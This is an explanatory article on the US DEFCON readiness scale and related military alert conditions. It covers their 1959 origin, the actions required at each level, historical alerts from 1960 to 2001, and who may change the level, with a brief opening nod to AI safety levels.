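# DEFCON and other military readiness conditions: levels that prescribe preparation, and what they teach about AI safety levels

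## Readiness levels, threat ratings and the creation of DEFCON

The defense readiness condition (DEFCON) is a five-level scale that the US armed forces use to set how prepared for war their units must be. DEFCON 5 is ordinary peacetime readiness and DEFCON 1 is the maximum. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the council of senior officers from the US services, created the scale in 1959 so that a short order would mean the same thing in every major command. The US military has several similar scales, including the force protection conditions (FPCON), which set security measures on bases. Since 2023, some AI developers have also published levels that specify the safeguards required for a model of a given ability.

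The Joint Chiefs' founding memo for DEFCON defined each of the five levels as a "readiness posture" and attached no likelihood of attack to any of them. Most people think of DEFCON as a gauge of how near the world is to nuclear war, and published histories describe it that way too. The Aviationist's *A Brief History of the DEFCON System* (2025) quotes the memo but opens by describing the system as a ranking of perceived nuclear threat.

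### Two kinds of scale

A threat rating is a level on a scale of danger, and whoever issues one is judging how likely some harm is or how bad it would be. A posture level is a level on a scale of preparation, and whoever issues one is ordering a certain set of preparations. They differ in how they can be wrong. A threat rating is wrong if the danger proves larger or smaller than the rating implied. A posture level can be wasteful, late or poorly obeyed, but events can't prove it false, because it is an order rather than a claim about the world.

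People on a US base in Florida see both a threat rating and a readiness level during the same storm. Forecasters give a hurricane a category based on its sustained wind speed, from category 1, which begins at 74 miles per hour, to category 5, which begins at 157. The category is the same whether the storm is heading for a city or for empty ocean. The base commander declares a hurricane condition, or HURCON. On Air Force bases, these conditions typically count down with the time left to prepare. At HURCON 4, destructive winds (above 50 knots, or 58 miles per hour) could arrive within 72 hours, at HURCON 3 within 48, at HURCON 2 within 24 and at HURCON 1 within 12. Each condition has its own checklist of tasks to finish by a set time, such as tying down loose equipment, flying aircraft to safer fields and closing up buildings.

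So a weak category 1 hurricane half a day away puts the base at HURCON 1, while a category 5 hurricane three days away puts it only at HURCON 4. Anyone who read HURCON as a measure of the storm's strength would rank the two storms in the wrong order.

The two kinds of scale are connected, since a commander needs a forecast to know which HURCON to declare. DEFCON levels also depend on the situation. The Federation of American Scientists' *DEFCON DEFense CONdition* gives the official definition of DEFCONs as "progressive alert postures", mainly for use between the Joint Chiefs and the commanders of unified commands (a unified command puts forces from several services under one commander). They are "graduated to match situations of varying military severity". Danger is therefore a reason for choosing a level, but the level itself describes the posture. An outsider who infers the danger from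 the posture is guessing at what the commander had in mind.

Officers who wrote such rules before DEFCON kept separate scales for readiness and threat. In November 1958 NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command for the air defense of North America, issued a regulation that included both. Its readiness conditions ran from Normal through Increased to Maximum. It also had three warnings about the enemy. Air Defense Warning Red meant that an attack by hostile aircraft or missiles was imminent or under way, Yellow meant that one was probable, and White meant that nobody considered one immediately probable or imminent.

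It mattered which of the two scales a rule referred to. Until mid-1959, an agreement with Canada let US interceptors carrying the MB-1, a nuclear air-to-air rocket, fly over a limited part of Canadian territory, and only during a Yellow or Red warning. NORAD's history of the second half of 1959 records that the replacement agreement dropped both the geographical limits and all mention of the warnings. It allowed interceptors under NORAD's control to carry nuclear weapons into Canadian airspace whenever NORAD's commander declared a condition of Air Defense Readiness or higher. The flights therefore no longer depended on somebody first judging an attack probable, because an order about the readiness of NORAD's own forces was enough.

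### The five levels

Each DEFCON has an exercise term, a two-word code name that units use in drills so that nobody mistakes a practice order for a real one. The descriptions below combine the wording of the 1959 memo with short summaries from the Federation of American Scientists.

| Level | Exercise term | General description |
|---|---|---|
| DEFCON 5 | Fade Out | Normal readiness, which forces can sustain indefinitely alongside routine training and equipping |
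| DEFCON 4 | Double Take | Normal readiness with a closer intelligence watch, continuing analysis of the area of tension and stronger security measures |
| DEFCON 3 | Round House | Certain portions of the force go above normal readiness |
| DEFCON 2 | Fast Pace | A further increase, short of the maximum; some deployments and selected civil actions may be necessary |
| DEFCON 1 | Cocked Pistol | Maximum readiness to carry out war plans |

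Popular versions of this table usually add a line about the enemy. In The Aviationist's version, DEFCON 2 applies when the military expects an attack, and DEFCON 1 means that an attack is imminent or has begun. These are reasonable guesses about when a president or commander would want each level, but the Joint Chiefs' definitions cover only what US forces do.

The definition of DEFCON 5 is the most informative of the five because in it the Joint Chiefs acknowledged a tradeoff. They called normal readiness the "optimum balance" between being ready and the routine work of training and equipping. An aircraft sitting armed at the end of a runway can't be used for a training flight, so each step up the scale reduces the training and equipping that the force will need later. Without this tradeoff, every unit could stay at DEFCON 1 and there would be no reason for a scale.

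The numbering confuses people because lower numbers mean higher readiness. Smithsonian magazine's *Go To DEFCON 3* notes that screenwriters often get this wrong, but it states the rule without explaining it. The most likely explanation is that the number works as a countdown, like the HURCON, with 1 as the last step to full readiness. An officer who hears "DEFCON 1" therefore knows it is the highest level, whereas "level 5" on a scale that counted up would mean little to someone who had forgotten how many levels there were. Counting down was still a choice, since the numbered steps on NORAD's older scale counted upward.

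### A different set of conditions in every command

By the late 1950s, US leaders had been putting forces on alert for a decade. The National Security Archive's *Alerts, Crises, and DEFCONs* (2021), a study of declassified records, traces the practice from Berlin in 1948 through Suez and Taiwan in the 1950s and describes it as almost routine. Smithsonian magazine traces the idea of graded combat readiness back at least to the First World War, but the services had no common scale. Each command had written its own readiness conditions, so the same degree of preparation could have different names in different headquarters.

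NORAD had already had trouble with readiness levels that had no preparations attached. The regulation it inherited from the Continental Air Defense Command (CONAD), the US command for air defense, set alert requirements only for normal conditions. When headquarters wanted more aircraft on alert during the 1958 Middle East crisis, it had to message each commander with the number and location of the additional aircraft. NORAD found this unsatisfactory. According to its history of that half-year, the new regulation of November 1958 fixed an alert standard in advance for every readiness condition, so that a commander-in-chief had only to declare the condition and subordinate commanders would know what standard to meet.

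Even the lowest condition now required specific preparations. Under Normal Readiness, every base had to keep two interceptors ready to launch within five minutes, which NORAD expected to raise the total on five-minute alert from about 97 to about 140. A quarter of the surface-to-air missile units had to be ready within 15 minutes and the rest within three hours. NORAD recorded that within a little over a month the Eastern Region was asking for relief, because it wanted the people and aircraft for proficiency training. In July 1959 headquarters partly relaxed the interceptor requirement but kept the condition's name. Squadrons in or beside an air defense identification zone, where fighters had to identify incoming aircraft, kept two interceptors on five-minute alert around the clock, and other bases did so only outside duty hours.

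These rules bound only NORAD's forces, however, and trouble came when commands with different rules had to work together. According to Smithsonian magazine, communication mix-ups during a joint air-defense exercise named Top Hand led to the five defense conditions in 1959. NORAD described a slower process, in which standardization had been under consideration since 1958 out of concern that such a "multiplicity of directives" could cause great confusion and misinterpretation in an emergency. The two accounts are compatible, since the exercise could have demonstrated a problem that staff officers had already seen, but the evidence for Top Hand's role is weaker than the evidence for the general disorder.

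The Joint Chiefs approved the uniform system on 25 August 1959. It took effect at one minute past midnight, Greenwich time, on 1 November, for all unified commands and all specified commands (those whose forces came from a single service, such as the Strategic Air Command with its nuclear bombers). In their memo, the Joint Chiefs said the system would make orders to the commands timely, accurate and clear, and would let the Joint Chiefs read the commands' readiness more quickly. If every headquarters reports its state in the same five terms, an officer in Washington can compare a command in Europe with one in the Pacific without learning each command's own terms. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Threats and Alerts* similarly describes the system as a way to raise alert levels on a systematic and coordinated basis.

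### Fitting NORAD's conditions to the new scale

Smithsonian magazine has the United States and Canada agreeing to the five conditions together. NORAD's records point to something less tidy. The Joint Chiefs could bind US commands, and CONAD was one. NORAD was not, because it answered to Canada as well. The Joint Chiefs therefore let international commands "key" their conditions to the new ones, meaning that such a command could keep its own scale as long as it had a fixed translation. (The two governments did sign an agreement that took effect on 2 October 1959, but it dealt with how they would consult each other before raising NORAD's readiness in a period of international tension.)

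NORAD chose to keep its own regulation for the time being, and to use the new terms in all its traffic with the Joint Chiefs about readiness conditions and exercises. NORAD set out the translation in this table:

| NORAD's existing condition | Uniform condition | Exercise term |
|---|---|---|
| Normal Readiness | DEFCON 5 | Fade Out |
| Normal Readiness (Increased Intelligence Watch) | DEFCON 4 | Double Take |
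| Increased Readiness: Condition 1 Alpha, Condition 2 Bravo | DEFCON 3 | Round House |
| Increased Readiness: Condition 3 Charlie, Condition 4 Delta | DEFCON 2 | Fast Pace |
| Maximum Readiness (Air Defense Readiness) | DEFCON 1 | Cocked Pistol |
| Maximum Readiness (Air Defense Emergency) | Defense Emergency; Air Defense Emergency | Hot Box; Big Noise |

The translation lost some detail. NORAD had four grades of Increased Readiness and the new scale had room for two, so a report of "DEFCON 3" left Washington unable to tell Alpha from Bravo. At the bottom the reverse happened, and what NORAD had treated as two forms of Normal Readiness became two separate levels. DEFCON 4 was thus still a normal state in NORAD's terms, with more attention to intelligence. (Alpha, Bravo, Charlie and Delta are also the names of today's force protection conditions, which are a separate scale.)

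Some later accounts mistakenly put Charlie and Delta under DEFCON 4. This contradicts NORAD's own table and would rank the two most demanding grades of Increased Readiness below the two milder ones. On 12 January 1960, according to NORAD's history of the second half of 1959, the command proposed adopting the Joint Chiefs' conditions outright and sent a rewritten regulation to Canada's Chiefs of Staff Committee for approval. The interim arrangement was then about ten weeks old. The same later accounts wrongly date the proposal to 12 January 1966.

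The new system was first used in May 1960, when a summit in Paris collapsed over the Soviet downing of an American U-2 spy plane and Secretary of Defense Thomas Gates raised the level from 4 to 3. He called the step "prudent", according to the Arms Control Association.

### Emergency conditions and watch conditions

The last row of NORAD's table lists two emergency conditions, or EMERGCONs, which are separate from the five DEFCONs and bring the number of alert conditions to seven. According to the Federation of American Scientists, a Defense Emergency follows a confirmed major attack on US forces overseas or on allied forces, or an overt attack on the United States itself, while NORAD's commander declares an Air Defense Emergency when an attack on North America by aircraft or missiles is probable, imminent or under way. Declaring an EMERGCON is a claim about the enemy, but it also changes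 posture automatically, because all other forces go to DEFCON 1.

Watch conditions, or WATCHCONs, set the level of intelligence effort. US and South Korean forces use them, mostly to monitor North Korea, on a scale from WATCHCON 4 in normal peacetime to WATCHCON 1 in war. Because the scale is separate from DEFCON, commanders can assign more reconnaissance and more analysts to a worrying sign without raising the readiness of combat units.

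## What each DEFCON level orders units to do

Units already have instructions for carrying out a change in DEFCON before the order arrives. According to Smithsonian magazine, when Washington put US forces on DEFCON 3 during an Arab-Israeli war in October 1973, the Pentagon told commanders to carry out their existing DEFCON 3 plans. Commanders could also take extra steps, within limits.

### How a change of level reaches a crew

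Bruce Blair, who later studied nuclear command at Princeton, was a launch officer at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana that night. He and a second officer were on duty in an underground capsule from which they could launch Minuteman missiles, nuclear missiles that could reach the Soviet Union. A voice network linked Malmstrom and every other Strategic Air Command (SAC) installation to headquarters in Nebraska. A warble tone sounded from the loudspeaker, and a voice told the crews to prepare for a coded message. The two officers got out their binders and grease pencils and learned that DEFCON 3 was in effect.

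Before acting on the message, they verified it with the other launch centers in their squadron. Then they made sure the blast doors were closed. Each officer opened a safe, took out a launch key and an authentication card (for checking that a launch order is genuine), and laid them on the console. The keys and cards stayed there until the alert ended, even when shifts changed. Officers coming off duty were under orders to stay at home, and Blair's order lasted two days.

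Blair said that laying out the keys in advance would save a little time if a launch order came, and that an officer in a hurry might forget the combination of his safe. He also thought the routine put a crew in "the right frame of mind". Nothing the two men did that night launched a missile or gave anyone permission to launch one.

Finally, units report their status to headquarters. *Peace . . . . is our Profession* (1991), Strategic Air Command's official account of its alert operations, describes giant maps and panels in SAC's underground command post that displayed the location and condition of the whole force. Headquarters needed the reports because units could take time to reach a declared level. A wing might hear of DEFCON 2 within minutes but still need days to finish work on bombers in the maintenance hangar.

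### One level, many plans

The Joint Chiefs defined DEFCON 3 as certain portions of the force going above normal readiness, which doesn't tell a missile crew what to do with its keys. The definition had to be general because the same five definitions covered bombers, aircraft carriers, radar stations and infantry, and an order to start the engines would not apply to a rifle company. The Joint Chiefs therefore defined roughly how far readiness should rise, and each command worked out which actions would raise it that far.

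In 1973, DEFCON 3 required crews on Guam to ready more bombers. Steve Winkle, a B-52 navigator, told Smithsonian magazine that his crew prepared two additional aircraft, handed them to other crews and then stood alert on a third. Each aircraft was fully fueled, loaded with nuclear bombs and carrying its war orders, a state SAC called "cocked". In the Mediterranean, the order had little immediate effect on the US Sixth Fleet, which was already operating at a high tempo close to Soviet warships.

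In August 1976, US forces in Korea went from DEFCON 4 to DEFCON 3 after North Korean soldiers killed two American officers in the border zone. Ground forces used hundreds of trucks to move artillery and ammunition to fortified bunkers near the border. Nike-Hercules missile batteries, which normally defended against aircraft, switched to ground targets. In a war, their job would have been to destroy North Korean radar sites.

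So the number means little to someone who doesn't have the plan. In January 1991 the captain of the battleship USS Wisconsin announced over the loudspeaker that the ship was at DEFCON 2. A newspaper reporter on board recalled that one officer grabbed a spy novel to find out what that meant.

One drawback of ready-made plans is that a level brings all of its actions at once. According to Blair, officials knew on 11 September 2001 that a worldwide DEFCON 3 was poorly suited to terrorists in hijacked airliners, but they chose it as the quickest way to secure the perimeters of US military bases. The same order also shut the blast doors at NORAD's mountain headquarters in Colorado and put bomber and missile bases on short-notice alert.

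### The 1964 checklist

The most detailed public list of actions comes from a once-secret checklist that the Strategic Air Command's (SAC) 55th Strategic Reconnaissance Wing used at Forbes Air Force Base in Kansas in September 1964. The National Security Archive's *How the Strategic Air Command Would Go to Nuclear War* (2019) presents it as the first full declassification of what SAC did at each DEFCON. The wing flew RB-47 jets, which recorded the electronic signals of hostile forces, and had a squadron of Atlas intercontinental missiles. Most of its instructions applied across SAC, so they also cover bombers.

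SAC used the verb "generate" for making an aircraft or missile that was not on alert ready to leave on its war mission.

| Level | Aircraft and crews | Missiles | Bases and headquarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEFCON 5 | Normal peacetime conditions | Normal peacetime conditions | Normal peacetime conditions |
| DEFCON 4 | Greater preparedness for a further rise | Greater preparedness for a further rise | More intelligence work and closer attention to security |
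| DEFCON 3 | Flying stays within a four-hour radius of the base | Crews work around the clock to generate missiles not yet on alert | Battle staffs assemble and prepare to disperse aircraft; guards tighten security; airborne command posts and radio relay aircraft take off |
| DEFCON 2 | SAC generates all its bombers at once; everyone returns from leave; first-wave crews stay on base and study their routes and targets | SAC generates the whole missile force; only crews may be at the control sites | Units stop all non-essential communications from missile sites |
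| DEFCON 1 | Crews start their engines, receive a coded message, shut the engines down and stay on board | Crews take their places at the launch consoles; launch generators go on line | Commanders keep the force ready to launch for as long as necessary |
| DEFCON 1M | No separate action listed | Crews run the countdown to the last point at which they can hold it | No separate action listed |

SAC spent many years at DEFCON 4, the second-lowest level. The move to DEFCON 3 affected the missile force most. It also seems to have been thorough, since 99.5 percent of US intercontinental missiles were on high alert at DEFCON 3 in October 1973, according to the National Security Archive.

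DEFCON 2 was a much bigger step for the bombers. Almost all flying stopped, apart from airborne alert missions, command posts and test aircraft, so that mechanics could get every bomber ready. SAC lost almost all of its flight training as a result. It also sought weapons from outside its own units. Under an agreement with the Air Force organization that tested missiles, SAC could take temporary control of any test missile in California or Florida that could carry a nuclear warhead and launch.

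DEFCON 1M isn't on the Joint Chiefs' scale. SAC added it for missiles, which the M presumably stood for. Other entries in the checklist were specific to the wing. SAC timed the raising of its forces from "A hour". Once a commander declared A hour, the 55th had to send 11 RB-47s to a base in Missouri. If war followed, three would fly to the Far East and eight to Europe.

Every entry is an action for someone to take, and none gives a probability of war. Even the additional intelligence work at DEFCON 4, the closest entry to an estimate, is an instruction to watch more closely. A wing commander who opened the checklist at DEFCON 2 would learn whom to recall from leave and which aircraft to arm, but would have to ask an intelligence officer how likely an attack was.

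### DEFCON 1 was not the order to attack

*A Full Retaliatory Response*, a Smithsonian Magazine article about the US nuclear war plan, describes DEFCON 1 as the level at which SAC's crews would drop bombs, but under the 1964 checklist they would have been sitting in parked aircraft with the engines off.

SAC sent its orders in two types of coded message. One type, Blue Dot, dealt with preparation, including changes of DEFCON. When the alert klaxon sounded, bomber crews started their engines while decoding the message. If it was a Blue Dot message ordering "Minimum Reaction Posture", they shut the engines down and waited on board.

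Crews needed Red Dot messages to launch and attack. Red Dot 1 ordered the bombers on daily alert to take off, but to fly only as far as a fixed point on their route and circle there until they heard more. SAC called this "positive control". Red Dot 4 sent them on to their targets and launched the missiles. In a slow escalation, a crew at DEFCON 1 therefore needed at least two more orders before it could attack. In a surprise attack on the United States, one might have been enough, because commanders could presumably have used Red Dot 4 alone to send every available bomber straight to its target.

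If SAC launched any of its alert aircraft under positive control, the launch itself put the command at DEFCON 1. The command could also be at DEFCON 1 without any bombers having left the ground.

### SAC in October and November 1962

SAC carried out most of this list during the Cuban missile crisis, which began when the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was secretly placing nuclear missiles in Cuba. SAC had already been keeping half of its bombers and tankers on ground alert since July 1961, with crews nearby and able to take off within about 15 minutes.

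President Kennedy announced the discovery on television on 22 October and declared a naval quarantine on further arms shipments. Most US forces went to DEFCON 3 that day. Sherwin (2020), in *Gambling with armageddon*, writes that SAC went further, to DEFCON 2, at 10 a.m. on 24 October, as the quarantine began. *Declassified SAC History Recounts Nuclear and Intelligence Operations during Cuban Missile Crisis*, Burr's summary of SAC's own Historical Study No. 90, puts SAC at DEFCON 2 within hours of the speech. Burr seems to have confused SAC's move to DEFCON 2 with the earlier move to DEFCON 3, since other accounts also give the 24th.

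According to Strategic Air Command's official account, SAC began preparing before Kennedy spoke, without waiting for a new level. Its preparations resemble the checklist of two years later. Battle staffs went on duty around the clock. SAC cancelled leave and recalled its people, and mechanics made aircraft in maintenance fit to fly a war mission. The command armed all its bombers with nuclear weapons. It also moved its B-47 medium bombers from their home bases to make them less vulnerable to surprise attack. History in Pieces' *Strategic Air Command* shows some of them parked at Memphis Airport.

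The missile force took longer. The number of operational missiles rose from 132 on 22 October to a peak of 182 on 3 November, according to Norris (2012), *The Cuban Missile Crisis*, which drew on SAC's history. The peak comprised 121 Atlas, 53 Titan and eight Minuteman missiles, and included nine missiles at test and training sites in California that SAC had added to its war plan. The count changed daily and sometimes hourly because a shortage of liquid oxygen or a maintenance problem could put a liquid-fuelled Atlas or Titan out of operation. The Minuteman was so new that the first one came on alert only on 27 October, and contractors had to stay at the sites to keep the missiles working.

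Published totals for the whole force differ mostly because they come from different days. Burr gives 1,436 bombers, 145 missiles and about 2,900 nuclear weapons ready by 24 October. Norris gives a maximum of 2,962 weapons on 4 November, and the usual figure for SAC's peak is about 1,479 strike aircraft. The best-known figure, also credited to Historical Study No. 90, is that 92.5 percent of SAC's weapon systems could launch within an hour. That isn't directly comparable with the 50 percent on alert before the crisis, because those aircraft had to take off within 15 minutes.

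SAC also kept some bombers permanently in the air, where an attack on their bases couldn't destroy them. American Heritage reports that the number rose from 12 before the crisis to 66 during it, with many circling over the Mediterranean and the North Atlantic. Burr puts it at 65 at any given moment. History in Pieces describes this as an eighth of SAC's long-range B-52s and says most of the others were on 15-minute ground alert. The fraction makes sense only for the B-52s, although accounts often apply it to all 1,436 of SAC's bombers, of which 65 is less than a twentieth.

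The literature gives at least four dates for the end of the alert. According to SAC's official account, the command returned to its normal alert posture on 20 November. Norris writes that SAC stayed at DEFCON 2 until 21 November, that its dispersed B-47s reached their home bases on the 24th, and that it was back at DEFCON 4 on the 27th. Burr dates the end of the high alert to the 24th. These dates are consistent if SAC stood down in stages, with an order on the 20th or 21st, some days at DEFCON 3 while the aircraft came home, and then a return to the usual level. Some accounts date the end of DEFCON 2 to 15 November, but this contradicts Norris's chronology.

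When the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev agreed to dismantle the missiles on 28 October, SAC had been at DEFCON 2 for four days, and it stayed there for another 24. Its count of ready weapons peaked a week after the agreement, because the last missiles and bombers took that long to prepare. Washington kept the level up because American officials weren't sure that Khrushchev would keep his word, and the two governments were still arguing over Soviet bombers in Cuba. Norris describes November as less tense than the weeks before, yet SAC's DEFCON was the same on 20 November as on 27 October. Other commands relaxed much sooner. In the Pacific, the strike aircraft that crews had loaded with nuclear weapons on 22 October came off that alert on 1 November, almost three weeks before SAC left DEFCON 2.

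## Who may change the level, and for which forces

An order to change DEFCON covers particular forces, so different forces can stand down at different times. In November 1962, nuclear-armed aircraft in the Pacific came off alert almost three weeks before Strategic Air Command (SAC) left DEFCON 2. Orders to change the level normally come from the president or the secretary of defense, acting through the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Commanders can also raise the level for their own forces, and where allied troops serve under the same commander, the allied government may have to agree.

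### From the president to the commander

*Emergency Action Procedures of the Joint Chiefs of Staff* (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 1979) was a secret rulebook for urgent orders, and the government later released it with large deletions. It put the "National Command Authorities" at the top of the chain of command. The term meant only the president and the secretary of defense, or their authorized deputies and successors. Their orders went through the Joint Chiefs to the commanders of the unified and specified commands. A 1986 law removed the Joint Chiefs as a body from this chain. Orders now go from the secretary to the commanders, usually through the chairman of the Joint Chiefs.

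The rules on who may declare each DEFCON are harder to find. The 1984 edition of the rulebook has a section headed "Authority to Declare" in its chapter on alert systems, but the released copy is blank under the heading. The Aviationist lists the president, the secretary, the Joint Chiefs and the commanders of the major commands as the people who determine the level. That list doesn't show which of them can act alone, and the best evidence for that is what officials have done.

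The system was created by memo SM-833-59 of August 1959 (revised in January 1961), which covers orders and reports between the Joint Chiefs and the commands below them. The Joint Chiefs wanted the system partly to see how ready each command was, so they evidently expected levels to differ between commands.

Presidents have rarely ordered a worldwide rise themselves. Secretary of Defense Thomas Gates raised the level in 1960, as did Secretary of Defense Donald Rumsfeld in 2001. In October 1973, Henry Kissinger and a group of senior officials chose DEFCON 3 at a late-night meeting in which President Nixon took no part, according to the Arms Control Association. Kissinger was secretary of state and national security adviser, neither of which placed him in the military chain of command. But Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger, one of the two people with authority over the forces, was also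 at the meeting.

Releasing nuclear weapons is a separate power. Under the 1984 rulebook, the president grants release through the Joint Chiefs to a commander.

In an attack, the decision could start much lower in the chain of command. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the commander of a single unified or specified command can confirm the attack that brings about a Defense Emergency. Either emergency condition sends all other forces to DEFCON 1, so one general or admiral could trigger maximum readiness everywhere.

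President Eisenhower wanted to hear of such a declaration at once. In a letter of 9 December 1959, held by the National Security Archive, the Pentagon described the new arrangements to his staff secretary. As soon as anyone declared either emergency condition, the president would join a telephone conference with the secretary of defense and the Joint Chiefs. By then the forces would already have orders to go to DEFCON 1, and the president would be discussing what to do next.

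Even without an attack, commanders can raise the level for their own units, and Smithsonian magazine reports that some have. This power matters more when other permissions depend on the level. In March 1959 NORAD asked the Joint Chiefs to let Alaskan Command launch nuclear-capable interceptors under a condition of Increased Readiness. It argued that Alaska was strategically placed and would have very little time to react. The Joint Chiefs agreed that December, for three types of aircraft carrying nuclear air-to-air rockets. From then on, declaring Increased Readiness in Alaska also allowed flights with nuclear weapons on board.

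### Several DEFCONs at once

The United States may not have a single DEFCON at a given time, because the White House and the Joint Chiefs can change the level for one service or region without changing it for the rest. On 27 October 1962, for example, SAC was at DEFCON 2 and most other US forces were at DEFCON 3.

White House staff had their own evacuation plan for that crisis. According to Smithsonian magazine, senior officials received pink cards that reserved them a seat on a helicopter out of Washington and gave the time and place of departure. Preparations began under DEFCON 3, and the evacuation was to follow immediately under DEFCON 2, which the United States planned to declare if it invaded Cuba. SAC had by then been at DEFCON 2 for three days, but the helicopters hadn't left. The evacuation evidently required a DEFCON 2 order that covered more than SAC.

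A worldwide order can also end at different times for different forces. The order of October 1973 covered all US forces worldwide. The Federation of American Scientists reports that SAC and the continental air defense command returned to their normal levels on 26 October, a day after the alert began. European Command followed on 31 October, except for the Sixth Fleet in the Mediterranean, which stayed at DEFCON 3 until 17 November.

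The best-documented cases are these:

| Date | Forces | Level | Who ordered it | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 1960 | US forces worldwide | DEFCON 3 | Secretary Gates, through the Joint Chiefs | Very briefly |
| October 1962 | Most US forces, with an exception in Europe | DEFCON 3 | Joint Chiefs, under President Kennedy | From 22 October into November |
| October 1962 | SAC | DEFCON 2 | Joint Chiefs, under President Kennedy | From 24 October to 20 or 21 November |
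| October 1973 | US forces worldwide | DEFCON 3 | Kissinger's group, through the Joint Chiefs | From 25 October to between 26 October and 17 November, depending on the command |
| August 1976 | US forces in Korea | DEFCON 3 | The Ford White House, through the Joint Chiefs | At least until the crisis eased on 21 August |
| January 1991 (disputed) | The battleship USS Wisconsin; in some accounts, SAC | DEFCON 2 | Unclear | Unknown |
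| September 2001 | US forces worldwide | DEFCON 3 | Secretary Rumsfeld | From 11 to 14 September |

According to Smithsonian magazine, the level has been raised worldwide four times since 1959, and for only some forces at least a dozen times. The dozen is a minimum because a commander who raises the level for one unit has little reason to announce it. None of the worldwide orders went beyond DEFCON 3. Their causes were a failed summit in 1960, missiles in Cuba in 1962, a war between other countries in 1973 and an attack by hijackers in 2001.

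In January 1991, as the war against Iraq began, the captain of the Wisconsin announced DEFCON 2 aboard the ship. Some later accounts say that SAC also went to DEFCON 2 then, but The Aviationist reports that SAC did so only once, in 1962. The evidence for the ship is better because it comes from someone who heard the announcement. A battleship about to enter combat could well have been at DEFCON 2 under a regional order, without any change for nuclear bombers in the United States. Later writers may have heard "DEFCON 2" and assumed that it meant SAC, as it had in 1962.

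The table also leaves out alerts that officials ordered without changing the DEFCON level. In October 1969 Nixon secretly told the Pentagon to raise the readiness of nuclear forces, hoping that a worried Soviet Union would help him negotiate with North Vietnam. According to the Arms Control Association, the "Joint Chiefs of Staff Readiness Test" put bombers on higher alert and included unusual maneuvers by aircraft carriers. Smithsonian magazine doesn't include it among the four times the DEFCON level was raised worldwide. A president can order individual actions from a DEFCON plan without ordering the rest.

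### Paris, May 1960

The Paris summit brought Eisenhower and Khrushchev together with the leaders of Britain and France two weeks after Soviet forces shot down the U-2 spy plane. Khrushchev demanded an apology for the US flights, didn't get one, and walked out on 16 May.

Gates was in Paris with Eisenhower. According to the Arms Control Association, senior US officials worried that the Soviet Union might move against the United States or its European allies, and Gates raised the level. The DEFCON system had been in force for six and a half months.

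The surviving messages suggest how the order travelled. The Joint Chiefs in Washington sent messages to the commander of US forces in Europe on 15 and 16 May, and he sent one back on the 16th. The first is dated the day before Khrushchev walked out, so officials had probably begun preparing before the summit formally failed. The Joint Chiefs also sent a message to the US Army attaché in Ottawa on 16 May. Canada had a right to be consulted about NORAD's readiness, but a message to an attaché on the day of the crisis looks more like notification.

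The alert was very brief. It was a precaution against something Khrushchev might do, and Gates could order it without first showing that an attack was likely.

### Securing the bases on 11 September 2001

Rumsfeld ordered DEFCON 3 within hours of the attacks on New York and the Pentagon, and forces were told to stand by for a possible move to DEFCON 2. President Bush was away from Washington that morning, and the order shows why it is useful for the secretary to have the authority to change the level too.

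Officials wanted the DEFCON 3 plans because they would secure bases quickly, although the plans were meant for war with another state. The armed forces already had a scale for terrorism, the force protection conditions (FPCON), but commanders can set FPCON for their own bases, whereas a worldwide DEFCON order reached every major command in one step. Speed probably mattered more in those hours than whether each action suited the danger. But according to Smithsonian magazine, the order also set off "continuity of government" routines, which were meant to keep the country's leaders alive in a nuclear war and restricted where the president and vice president could go.

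The level returned to DEFCON 4 on 14 September, according to The Aviationist, probably because the bases were by then secure and the armed forces no longer needed a nuclear-war plan to keep them that way. Few people in Washington can have believed that the danger from terrorists had passed in three days.

### Canada's say in NORAD's readiness

NORAD's American commander led forces from both the United States and Canada, so raising their readiness could draw Canada into a war it had not chosen. Canadian officials were already uneasy about US alerts. State Department memos from 1959, published by the National Security Archive, report their growing anxiety that nuclear-armed SAC bombers flying over Canada might set off a war between East and West.

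The agreement that took effect on 2 October 1959 covered periods of international tension in which political considerations were overriding. Before NORAD raised its readiness in such a period, the US Joint Chiefs and Canada's Chiefs of Staff Committee each had to consult their own political leaders and then agree with each other. The two governments would consult each other in parallel. NORAD's commander would receive the best available information about the world situation so that he could anticipate a change in either direction.

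If the governments authorized a rise while they were still consulting, they would also agree on whether to announce it and how to word the announcement. Whenever possible, each country's military chiefs would hear in advance about any important training exercise, so that neither government had to answer to its public for an alert it knew nothing about.

These arrangements applied in periods of tension. In an attack, NORAD's commander could declare an Air Defense Emergency. The arrangements suited a crisis slow enough for two cabinets to discuss, but three years later Washington gave Canada about two hours' notice.

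### Europe and Canada in October 1962

Accounts differ on which forces in Europe the DEFCON 3 order of 22 October 1962 exempted. The Federation of American Scientists names the US Air Forces in Europe, while others name US Army Europe. The army is more likely, because the Federation's page is unreliable on this crisis, wrongly dating SAC's return to DEFCON 3 to 1965. But both forces belonged to US European Command, so each account may describe part of a wider exemption.

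The reason for caution in Europe is easier to establish. General Lauris Norstad led European Command but was also NATO's supreme commander, and any alert he ordered for American troops would have worried 14 allied governments. NATO had its own alert system, and the Joint Chiefs' later rulebook listed NATO's equivalents for the US conditions. Britain's prime minister, Harold Macmillan, told Norstad on 22 October that he would not agree to a NATO alert at that stage, pointing out that mobilization had sometimes caused wars.

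In Ottawa, a former US ambassador briefed Prime Minister John Diefenbaker shortly before Kennedy's speech. Diefenbaker had expected to be consulted, as the 1959 agreement provided, but found that the US government had already decided. When he was asked to raise Canada's NORAD forces to the equivalent of DEFCON 3, he refused until his cabinet had met. The cabinet discussed the request on 23 October and put off a decision.

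Canada's defence minister, Douglas Harkness, told the service chiefs to carry out most of the preparations quietly, without declaring the higher level or waiting for Prime Minister Diefenbaker's approval. Diefenbaker formally approved the higher level on 24 October, after SAC had gone to DEFCON 2. For about two days, American and Canadian crews under the same NORAD commander were officially at different levels while doing much of the same work.

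Because of Harkness's instructions, the delay did little military harm. Canadian crews also tracked Soviet submarines to free the US Navy for the quarantine of Cuba. One sailor later recalled contacts only 30 to 50 miles off Nova Scotia, closer than he had known before. But Canada's forces were readier that week than its official level implied, so anyone who relied on the level would have been misled.

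### Joint control in Korea

In August 1976, the White House raised the DEFCON level for US forces in Korea after two American officers were killed. The American commander there, General Richard Stilwell, and South Korea's president, Park Chung-hee, had intense discussions with Washington about how to respond to the killings, but Smithsonian magazine describes the DEFCON change as an American decision.

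Two years later the two countries created the Combined Forces Command, led by an American general with a South Korean deputy. Its commander answers to both governments, and, as with NORAD, both must agree to any change in the joint force's DEFCON.

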